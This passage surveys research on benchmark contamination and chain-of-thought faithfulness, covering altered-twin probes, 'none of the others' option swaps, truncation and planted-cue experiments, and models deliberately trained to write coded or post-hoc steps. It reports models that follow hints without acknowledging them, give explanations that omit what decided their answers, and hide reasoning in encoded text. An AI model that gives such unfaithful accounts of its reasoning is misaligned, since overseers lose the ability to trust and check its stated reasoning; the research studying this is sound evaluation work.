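1. Make an altered twin of every question in a benchmark. One language model rewrites the story, changes the numbers to others of about the same size, and works out the new answer. Two other models check the result, and the twin counts only if both accept it.
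2. Force an immediate answer to both versions. If the tester can prefill the model's reply, it begins with "The final answer is" and an open box, so that the model has to fill in the answer next. Otherwise, the tester adds an instruction to give the answer and nothing else.
3. Score the model on the originals and on the twins.
4. Test whether it did significantly better on the originals.

The twins must be as hard as the originals, or a gap could simply reflect difficulty. Five students checked 100 twins from each of two benchmarks. They found 99 correct in each set and judged 93 and 94 equal in difficulty to their originals. Among the rest, harder twins outnumbered easier ones by only two or three in each set.

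The probe has four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of forced answers that are right.
- **Consistency** is the share of forced answers that match what the model says when it can write out its steps. This measure doesn't require an answer key.
- **First-token probability** is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the right answer.
- **All-token probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the right answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

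The probabilities can show that a model leans towards the right answer even when it gives a wrong one, so a test that uses them needs fewer questions. However, not every service provides them.

For accuracy and consistency, the researchers use McNemar's test. It excludes pairs where the model succeeded or failed on both versions, and tests whether the model succeeded on the original in more of the remaining pairs than chance would explain. For the probabilities, they redraw the sample of questions 10,000 times to see how much the gap varies. Both methods give a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the benchmark were clean.

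They then convert the p-value into a score called Contamination Confidence, C:

BF = 1 / (−e · p · ln p)

C = BF / (BF + 1)

BF, a Bayes factor, measures how many times better the data fit contamination than no contamination. If p is 0.01, its natural logarithm is about −4.605, so BF = 1 / (2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605), which is about 8, and C is 8/9, or about 0.89. If p is above 1/e (about 0.37), the researchers set BF to 1, so C is 0.5, which means there is no evidence either way.

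A score of 0.89 means that the benchmark is at most 89% likely to be contaminated, assuming that contamination was as likely as not before the test. C is an upper limit because the formula gives the largest Bayes factor that the p-value could support. If the chance of contamination before the test was 10%, the same result would raise it to 47% at most.

Lan and colleagues also present C as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but the gap in accuracy is a better guide to how much the model remembers, because C depends heavily on the number of questions. For one model they had contaminated on purpose, a gap of ten percentage points gave a C of 0.58 with 50 questions and 1.00 with 1,000.

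### What the probe found

The developers of DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math have confirmed that they trained the models on part of the MATH collection. GSM1K, a set of school problems in the style of GSM8K, was released after both models' training data cutoffs. The table shows the share of problems the models answered correctly when they had to reply without writing out steps.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Altered twin |
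|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math on MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math on MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math on GSM1K | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math on GSM1K | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |

On MATH, both models scored 17 to 18 points higher on the originals than on the twins, and C was 1.00 for both. On GSM1K, neither model scored significantly higher on the originals, and C was 0.50. The GSM1K result serves as a control because the researchers made those twins by the same method. If the method generally produced harder questions, scores should have fallen there too.

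Both models kept more than half of their advantage on reworded questions. Much of what they had memorized was therefore tied to the meaning of the question rather than its exact words.

With no steps, the models also solved a good share of the twins, whose answers they can't have recalled. If recall and latent computation succeed independently, and Qwen2.5-Math recalls a share r of the answers and computes 31.3% of the rest, then r + (1 − r) × 0.313 = 0.493. By this rough estimate, the model could recall about 26% of the answers in a benchmark it had certainly trained on.

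Lan and colleagues also contaminated a model themselves by training Qwen2.5-Math on six rewordings of each question in one half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. On a sample of 1,000 original questions from that half, the model got 26.7% right without steps, compared with 16.7% of the twins. On the other half, C stayed between 0.55 and 0.64 across the four measures. They repeated the experiment with another model on questions about physics, chemistry, business and finance, and the probe again separated the two halves.

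These verdicts apply to a whole benchmark, not to any single answer. Suppose Qwen2.5-Math answers 160 to Jack's problem without writing out steps, then gets the twin wrong. It may have recalled the 160, but one failure is weak evidence of that because the model fails most twins anyway. If it gets both right, it can evidently do the calculation without written steps, but it may still have recalled the answer to the original.

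The probe is harder to run on a model available only through a company's interface, because the model may not follow the instruction not to reason. GPT-4o followed it on 93% to 94% of questions from MATH-500 and its twins, and GPT-5.1 on about 99%. Both always followed it on GSM8K. Lan and colleagues warn that such instructions may work less well as developers train models more heavily to reason step by step. A tester therefore has to check the length of the replies and any reported count of hidden reasoning tokens.

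On MATH-500, GPT-4o got 38.0% of the originals and 32.9% of the twins right, with a C of 0.98. GPT-5.1 got 39.6% and 37.6% right, with a C of 0.55. The researchers draw no conclusion about what was in GPT-5.1's training data.

Accuracy can miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math got 34.0% of MATH-500 and 32.4% of the twins right, for a C of only 0.52, so someone who could see only the answers might have concluded that the benchmark was clean. But the average probability it gave the first token of the right answer was 0.356 on the originals and 0.269 on the twins, a difference that put C above 0.998. Exact-wording probes had also found strong signs of MATH-500 in a closely related model.

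### New numbers with the steps left in

Many researchers change the questions but let models reason as usual. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. They reported lower scores on the variants across 25 models and took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning.

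Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of those models. Fifty variants of one question template are not independent, because a template that is hard for a model is hard in every variant. Their analysis therefore gave each template its own level of difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have memorized some of the originals, since 100 questions are too few to detect a small effect reliably.

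They also found that the variants contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question:

γ = log n₁ + log n₂ + log n₃ + …

The value of γ is 3.76 for Jack's problem (12, 80 and 6) and 3.83 for its twin (15, 90 and 5), so the two are well matched. The variants in GSM-Symbolic were less well matched, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

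They then changed the worked examples that came before each question, to find out what was going wrong. The results differed from model to model:

- Phi-2 no longer did worse on the variants when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer. Its problem was probably arithmetic.
- Gemma-2b recovered when the examples led it to list the known quantities before solving. It had probably lost track of which number belonged to what.
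- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were largely unaffected by the size of the numbers, and did worse on the variants only with the original worked examples. For these two, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

They call these diagnoses hypotheses. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now old. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic, and every one scored lower than it did on GSM8K. A drop in every model is unlikely to be chance, but larger numbers in the questions could also lower every model's score.

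### Same meaning or same words?

Comparing two kinds of edit to a question helps separate recall from general sensitivity to change. The first is a paraphrase, which keeps the answer the same. The second is a small change to a number, which changes the answer but few of the words. If unfamiliar text simply makes the model less accurate, it should do worse after either edit. If the model recalls the answer from the question's general meaning, it should get the paraphrase right but give the old answer when the number changes.

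Liu and colleagues made both edits to problems that their models could solve without steps, then repeated the test with steps allowed. For their largest model in English, the rate of old answers fell from 32% to 20%, and accuracy on the paraphrases rose from 81% to 99%. So the model could usually work out the new answer if allowed to write out steps, even when it had given the old one without them.

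Both no-steps figures probably overstate how much the model depended on memory, partly because some number changes left the answer the same. The researchers also gave the model ten attempts at each question and scored it on whether the answer appeared in any of them. They had chosen questions that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts, some perhaps by luck. It would probably have missed a few of these if asked the same questions again, so rewording may not account for the whole fall to 81%.

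A more drastic edit swaps the answer with one of the given numbers. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. Jack's problem would become "A stack of books is 12 inches thick. An inch holds 80 pages, and the books average 160 pages. How many books are there?" The answer would be 6.

Reversing a question can make it much easier or harder, so a change in score can't show how much a model remembered. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 56.8% on the original problems and 37.5% on the reversed ones. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 4.6% on the originals to 36.8% on the reversed problems. The pattern of failures is more informative. Models from the same family tended to fail the same reversed problems after solving the originals, while models from different families overlapped less. If difficulty were the only cause,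 different families should have failed on more of the same problems. Shared training data could explain the pattern, but so could shared training methods.

Zhao and colleagues also report that models sometimes answered the reversed question with the original answer, which they describe as memorisation-like behaviour. But the reversed question contains the original answer, so a model that replies 160 may have copied it from the line about the average number of pages.

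### Taking away the right answer

Multiple-choice questions can be changed in another way, which works in subjects without numbers. If Jack's problem came with the options 120, 160, 180 and 240, replacing 160 with "None of the other answers" would make that the right choice. A memorized answer of 160 would no longer match any option, so the model would have to determine that the other three are wrong.

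Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, did this to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and to 950 unpublished questions from a Spanish university-entrance exam. Here are some of the results for the English versions.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, right option replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
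| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memory. This is hard to accept as the main explanation, because the models lost almost as much accuracy on the private exam, which was unpublished and so can't have been memorised. At most, the difference between the two losses is a sign of contamination, and the exams also differ in other ways.

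In the researchers' averages, models lost slightly more on translated questions than on questions in their original language. The loss on MMLU was 58.4% in Spanish and 56.9% in the original English, and the loss on the Spanish exam was 50.2% in English and 49.8% in the original Spanish. The researchers nevertheless cite translation as further evidence, saying that models lost more on questions in their original language because they were more likely to have seen them.

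GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that simply couldn't recall a memorized answer should have guessed, so this one must have been biased against the new option. "None of the others" is seldom the right answer in ordinary exams, and a model could learn that from its training data without having seen any of these questions.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the format itself by giving 28 models MMLU questions in which "None of the above" replaced either the right answer or a wrong one. Scores fell by 30% to 50% when it replaced the right answer, but hardly changed when it replaced a wrong one. The models therefore had trouble when they had to choose the phrase, not whenever it was among the options.

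People also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study of exams in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. Students may recognise a right answer without knowing enough to reject every alternative, and the same could be true of a model.

When Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on other questions in this format, its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was right. If its original failures had come from memorised answers, practice with the format shouldn't have fixed so many of them. But part of the gain came from the model picking "none of the above" more often, since its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where that answer was wrong.

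*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical version of the test. The study used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, with a prompt to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

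The clinician's check matters because medical exams often ask for the best option, and a second-best one may still be defensible. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost the least accuracy, as they also did among the newer models in the Spanish study. Reasoning may help a model do without the familiar answer, but these models could also just be better at following unusual instructions. Bedi and colleagues had no unpublished questions for comparison, so their result is stronger evidence that the models are fragile than it is for any particular cause.

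Another medical audit, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, first asks each model the original MedQA questions and continues only with those it gets right. This filters out questions the model couldn't answer to begin with, but it keeps lucky guesses, which would look like lost knowledge if the model missed them on the second attempt. Asking the unchanged questions again would show how many right answers disappear by chance.

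### When the old answer comes back

A model can get an altered question wrong for many reasons, but giving the original question's answer is much stronger evidence that it is relying on memory. In the twin of Jack's problem, no obvious mistake with the numbers gives 160, so a model that answers 160 has probably recalled it from the original.

The evidence is weaker if only one number has changed. Suppose Jack has 5 books instead of 6, and everything else stays the same. The right answer is now 192, but a model that misreads the 5 as a 6 will calculate the old answer, 160. Changing several numbers makes this kind of error unlikely. Researchers can also check how often a model that never saw the original question gives the old answer, which shows how common the mistake is without retrieval.

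*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, gives a model examples of the new rules, and counts how often its answers would be right in ordinary arithmetic. Small Qwen2.5 models kept giving ordinary answers even after many examples, and the 32-billion-parameter version adapted only partly. The test shows a strong habit, but the models may have calculated each ordinary answer by the familiar rules rather than recalled it.

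Models may also treat an alteration as a typo and answer the original question. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this on slightly altered school problems. Even with a prompt meant to prevent such corrections, scores averaged more than 45% lower on the altered problems than on the originals. The prompt also made some models so strict that, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned what "fair" meant and didn't give a definite answer. Such a warning can cause new errors, so researchers also need to test it on the original questions.

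*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these controls and used more recent models. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days. The researchers made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They turned extended reasoning off and asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six of the riddles each.

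| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least and it usually gave a plain answer. People found the altered riddles much easier, so the models' lower scores can't be due to harder questions. The form of the question also didn't mislead most people into looking for a trick.

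Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each riddle to complete, to check whether they had memorised it. Some models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General difficulty with unusual questions wouldn't produce this pattern, because it wouldn't depend on which riddles the model had memorised.

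Even so, not every wrong answer was remembered. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models gave a far-fetched explanation where none was needed. That figure counts any such explanation, whether the model repeated the one about the horse or made up a new one. In some cases, a model may have remembered only that such riddles have a clever answer, and then worked one out.

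## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Forcing an immediate answer removes a model's whole chain of thought. Researchers can also keep the steps but change what they say, then see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made four kinds of edit that other researchers still use:

- Truncation: cut the steps off after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer.
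- Added mistakes: have another model write a wrong version of one sentence, then let the first model continue from there.
- Filler: replace the steps with a string of dots.
- Paraphrase: have another model reword the beginning of the steps without seeing the question, then let the first model continue.

For the problem about Jack's books, the two causal orders lead to different predictions.

| Edit | Answer-first (recall or latent computation) | Steps-first |
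|---|---|---|
| All the steps cut | 160 | No reliable answer |
| "12 × 80 = 960" changed to "12 × 80 = 980" | 160 | About 163, from 980 ÷ 6 |
| Steps replaced with dots | 160 | No reliable answer |
| Steps reworded | 160 | 160 |

Replacing the written steps with dots gives the model extra forward passes without any written content. If it does better with dots than with no steps, it is probably using those passes to do computation that it doesn't write down. Rewording the steps tests whether their exact phrasing carries information that a reader wouldn't notice. If it does, the answer should change.

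Models don't always match these predictions. A model that relies on its steps may correct the 980, and a model that already had the answer may follow the mistake, as Cox and colleagues found.

### Tasks on which the steps matter

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. When they cut the chain short or added a mistake to it, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the chain came before the edit. The area over that curve is roughly the average share of answers that changed, so it is 0 if no answers changed. Here are the results for five of the eight sets.

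| Questions | Area over the curve, truncation | Area over the curve, mistakes | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

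Writing out the steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The LogiQA result shows that an answer can depend on the steps even when they hardly improve accuracy.

In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written steps, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an answer option, and chose 4.67%. The correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%, so the model was evidently not relying on an answer it had stored separately from the written steps.

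Dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and rewording the steps hardly changed it. So these results showed no sign that this model computed silently during the dots, or that useful information was hidden in the phrasing.

The results also depended on the size of the model. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without steps, especially when the sums were easy. We would expect this if larger models can do more of the reasoning without writing it out. It also means we can't use the figures from 2023 to determine which tasks a current model needs written steps for.

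Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar pattern among individual questions. They recorded the probability p that a small model gave to each of n options before writing any steps, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

H measures the model's uncertainty, from 0 when it is certain of one option to 1 when it gives them all equal probability. When Mistral-7B started out more certain on common-sense questions, it wrote shorter steps, gave fewer reasons against the other options and more often argued for its original choice. Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. Easy questions could produce part of the pattern, since they can make the model more certain and also need less explanation.

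*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) applied Lanham's edits to two models that reason about sound. It reports that truncation, mistakes and dummy Latin text changed the models' answers, while rewording the steps almost never did. The answers therefore depended on the content of the steps, though the steps could have left out other influences.

A paraphrase can alter the argument as well as the wording. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares languages, paraphrasing changed 16% of answers, while added mistakes changed only 8%. Each mistake replaced a single word with its opposite, whereas the paraphrases rewrote much of the chain. The paper therefore counts paraphrasing as a form of damage. If an answer changes after a paraphrase, the most likely reason may be that the paraphrase lost part of the argument.

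### Reading the answer off the last line

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 160". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed that this line can largely determine the results when researchers alter a finished solution. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, school problems with worked solutions and changed the numbers and operations in one third of each solution. The model got 97% right with intact solutions and did just as well when the errors were in the first or middle third. When the errors were in the last third, accuracy fell to 21%.

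Without the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the original drop had therefore come from changing the stated answer, so that drop is weak evidence that the model relies mainly on the last steps. Garcia then combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B, correct | Qwen3-8B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
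| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last line of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. Larger versions followed a wrong last line less often, 6% of the time with 14 billion parameters and 1% with 32 billion, the largest model in the study. A more forcefully worded wrong ending misled the 7-billion version every time.

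These models' answers seem to depend on the steps they write. Garcia stopped the models partway through their own solutions and asked for an immediate answer. Qwen 2.5-3B got 1.5% of 200 problems right before writing any steps, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. Of the problems it eventually solved, it had the right answer after the first step in only 3.5%, compared with 4.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

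So the models mostly needed the steps to reach an answer, but copied the last line when they read a finished solution. Swapping that line tests how a model reads a chain, and the result can mislead readers about how the model produced its answer. The early-stopping figures may somewhat understate what the models could do without writing steps, because a model may respond badly to an abrupt request for an answer. The mathematics model that Lan and colleagues tested did much better on similar problems when it had to answer at once.

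Garcia's finding also affects how we read the truncation results. On algebra, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested rarely settled on its final answer before the last two sentences of its reasoning, perhaps partly because it stated the answer there. Their test with added mistakes is less vulnerable to this problem, because the model wrote a new ending after each mistake. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes corrupting individual steps to find where their influence peaks, but the peak could simply mark where the answer appears.

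Garcia recommends that researchers confirm the model does much worse without the steps, record where the answer appears in the chain, and corrupt each part of the chain separately.

### Giving a model the answer, the steps or both

In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind the completion probe, varied how much of the solution a model could see. They used 158 school-level problems in Chinese, each a slightly altered version of a familiar one. A model that already had the right answer wrote the steps. These are the averages for the five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that were tested in all five conditions.

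| What the prompt contained besides the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 89% |
| Steps that included the answer | 77% |
| The same steps with the answer masked | 58% |
| The same steps without any sentence that revealed the answer | 46% |
| Nothing | 29% |

Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that the models relied heavily on an answer they could see in the prompt. The steps also helped, since accuracy was 17 points higher with them than without, even after the researchers had removed the sentences that revealed the answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' memory is tied to answers more than to patterns of reasoning, but the experiment can't show this, because the models didn't have to remember an answer that was in the prompt.

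When the researchers paired the right answer with steps from the unaltered problem, the models got 57% right. When they paired the right steps with the unaltered problem's answer, the models got 41% right, and when both came from the unaltered problem, they got 8% right. The answer had more influence than the steps, but both had an effect.

The researchers also gave models the right answer and told them it was incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 still got 51% right, compared with 23% when it saw no answer. It may have checked the answer and found that it worked, or just failed to ignore it.

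Across ten models, only about 20% of replies acknowledged the supplied answer, from 7% for QwQ-32B to 40% for a version of Grok 3 mini. Some of the other replies didn't rely on it, because the models could solve about 28% of the problems without help. But with the answer supplied, their accuracy rose far above that, so many others must have relied on it without saying so.

### Cues planted in the prompt

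Planted cues test this omission more directly. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. As Lanham and colleagues describe the result, the models gave the favoured answer but explained it without mentioning the examples. The method resembles the stocking study, in which the experimenters knew about an influence that shoppers left out of their explanations. It has three steps:

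1. Ask a question with no cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user favours it.
3. When the model switches to that option, check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

The model takes the answer from the prompt, not from memory, so the researchers know what caused the switch. To confirm this, they also need to know how often the model changes its answer when they repeat the question without a cue.

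*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) used this test on medical questions. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, Claude chose that answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Between 72% and 82% of answers changed from the model's original choice to the hinted one, so most of these were real switches. Claude mentioned a wrong hint about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

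*Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often newer reasoning models, which write at length before answering, acknowledge the cue. A Claude Sonnet model and a separate automated pipeline each judged whether the models had done so.

| Type of cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 36% | 69% |
| Sycophancy | 54% | 97% |
| Metadata | 70% | 60% |
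| Grader | 78% | 81% |
| Unethical | 79% | 88% |

The paper describes consistency and sycophancy cues as social pressure, and the grader and unethical cues as offers of an answer that would break a rule. Models were least open about social pressure in Claude Sonnet's results, but in the pipeline's results they acknowledged sycophancy cues more often than any other kind. An explanation can repeat a user's suggestion without saying that it decided the answer, and the two methods may have treated such cases differently. Because their results differ so much, an acknowledgement rate means little unless we know what counted as an acknowledgement.

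If a model adopts an answer suggested by a planted cue and never mentions the cue, its explanation is incomplete. The answer may still have depended on the written steps, because the cue could have led the model to write a biased argument that then produced the answer. Truncating the steps would show that they mattered, but only the planted cue would reveal what they left out.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into a model's private reasoning and checked whether the model disclosed their influence. One such thought was to leave Einstein out of a reply because his name "has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups"; in an extreme version, the reason was hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts affected the replies but the models did not admit it, so a model's later explanation can be unfaithful even when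 its answer depended on the written steps.

A model's explanation can omit an influence on its answer even when no experimenter has planted one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. The right answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other, but models sometimes systematically favoured the same answer to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that a river in India was not south of a salt flat in Argentina, and gave their hemispheres as the reason. With the places reversed, it usually answered "no" again, in one reply on the grounds that "south of" meant little for places so far apart.

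By strict criteria, GPT-4o-mini answered 13.5% of question pairs inconsistently, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did so for 0.04%. In about half of the inconsistent pairs, models changed the facts they cited but not their line of argument. They may have chosen facts to fit an answer, or the new wording may have led them to recall different facts. In about 18% of the inconsistent pairs, they cited the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

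### Right answers after wrong steps

The steps and the answer can also mismatch when nobody has edited the steps. Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "restoration error" for a mistake that a model makes in its steps and then silently corrects. In one example problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is 0. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change, and went on to reach the right answer.

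The researchers looked for such cases in five models that did not use extended thinking. They collected solutions to school problems, harder competition problems, and questions on mathematics and physics. Another model then checked the solutions in several passes and flagged between 0 and 0.12% of the correct solutions to the school problems, and at most 2.14% of the correct solutions in any set.

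Arcuschin and colleagues report this as a negative result, as they found no restoration errors except those likely due to contamination. All the questions predated the models' training cutoffs, so a model could have remembered an answer and returned to it after a mistake. They also found that models had memorised some problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Gemini 2.0 Pro, for example, supplied a length of 11 that the researchers had left out of the prompt.

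That makes recall possible, but it doesn't show that the flagged answers were recalled. The search for restoration errors didn't include the Putnam set, and a model can also recover from an error by rereading the question. In the banana example, "y = 2 × y" may have been a slip in notation, and "twice as many" was still in the prompt. Some of the flags are also doubtful. One was for a remark that someone should stand at least a foot beyond a dragon's flames, which the solution never used. Altered twins would help by ruling out recall.

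The researchers did find unacknowledged leaps in logic on problems that were probably new to the models. One 2024 Putnam problem asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model showed that n = 1 works, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but its steps did not prove it.

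On older Putnam problems, 13 of the model's 69 correct solutions contained a leap like this, compared with 5 of 114 when it used extended thinking. The model may have guessed or generalised from a small case, so a gap in the argument doesn't prove that it remembered the answer.

### Models trained to explain a supplied answer

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not independently check how their model reached its answers. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), Liu, Williams-King and colleagues tried to get around this by building models with known faults. They trained copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle, such as counting the business days between two dates. One copy's prompts contained the right answer, and it learned to write plausible steps before repeating that answer. Another learned to write its steps in a code, and a third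 learned to write about an unrelated puzzle before giving the right answer.

Their measure of necessity compares p, the probability of the answer after the steps, with q, its probability when the model may not write any:

Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If the answer's probability is 0.9 with the written steps and 0.01 without them, the score is about 0.96, which means the model needed the steps. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is 0. The formula can exaggerate small differences between high probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.9, the score is still about 0.83, although the model would give the same answer 90% of the time without the steps.

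Two similar measures replace the steps, one with a paraphrase and the other with reasoning about another puzzle. Each of the three measures detected the fault it was meant for. Necessity flagged the model that explained a supplied answer, paraphrasing flagged the coded steps, and irrelevant reasoning flagged the model that worked silently. The signals weren't always stable, and on one puzzle the signal for coded steps weakened as training went on.

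When Liu and colleagues removed the steps, they left the supplied answer in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it. Their success with supplied answers shows only that the measure responds when an answer is available from somewhere other than the steps, not whether it would detect an answer recalled from training. Necessity would also be low if the model computed the answer internally without relying on the written steps. Liu and colleagues also didn't predict how the other two measures would respond to post-hoc explanations.

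### How a visible answer shapes the steps

Developers often have good answers to questions but no worked steps to train a model on. One solution is to show a model the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps, much as Evans and Wason asked people to justify a solution. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the visible answer influences steps written this way, which they call anchoring. They used three measures:

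- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the steps, excluding words already in the question.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the model is about each next token when it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the steps.

For steps of T tokens, trajectory anchoring is the average difference between two entropies:

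A = (1/T) · Σ [H(next token | question, steps so far) − H(next token | question, answer, steps so far)]

A is 0 if seeing the answer makes no difference to what the model writes next. The researchers used questions from a public chat site, with whole replies as answers rather than single numbers. They tried a plain request for steps, an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end, and a method in which the model first writes an abstract outline. The scores below are on a scale with steps written without the answer at one end and the answer itself, pasted in as the steps, at the other.

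| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the word overlap between the steps and the answer, but made each next token depend more on the answer. Someone who checked only the overlap would have thought the instruction helped. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and keep thinking of it. A similar mechanism may be at work in the model, but their measures don't show what it was doing internally.

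Reading the steps didn't clearly reveal the change either. The researchers asked two newer models to rate how much the steps seemed to depend on the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave slightly higher ratings to steps written under the instruction to hide it than to those written for the plain request, and GPT-5.4 gave slightly lower ones.

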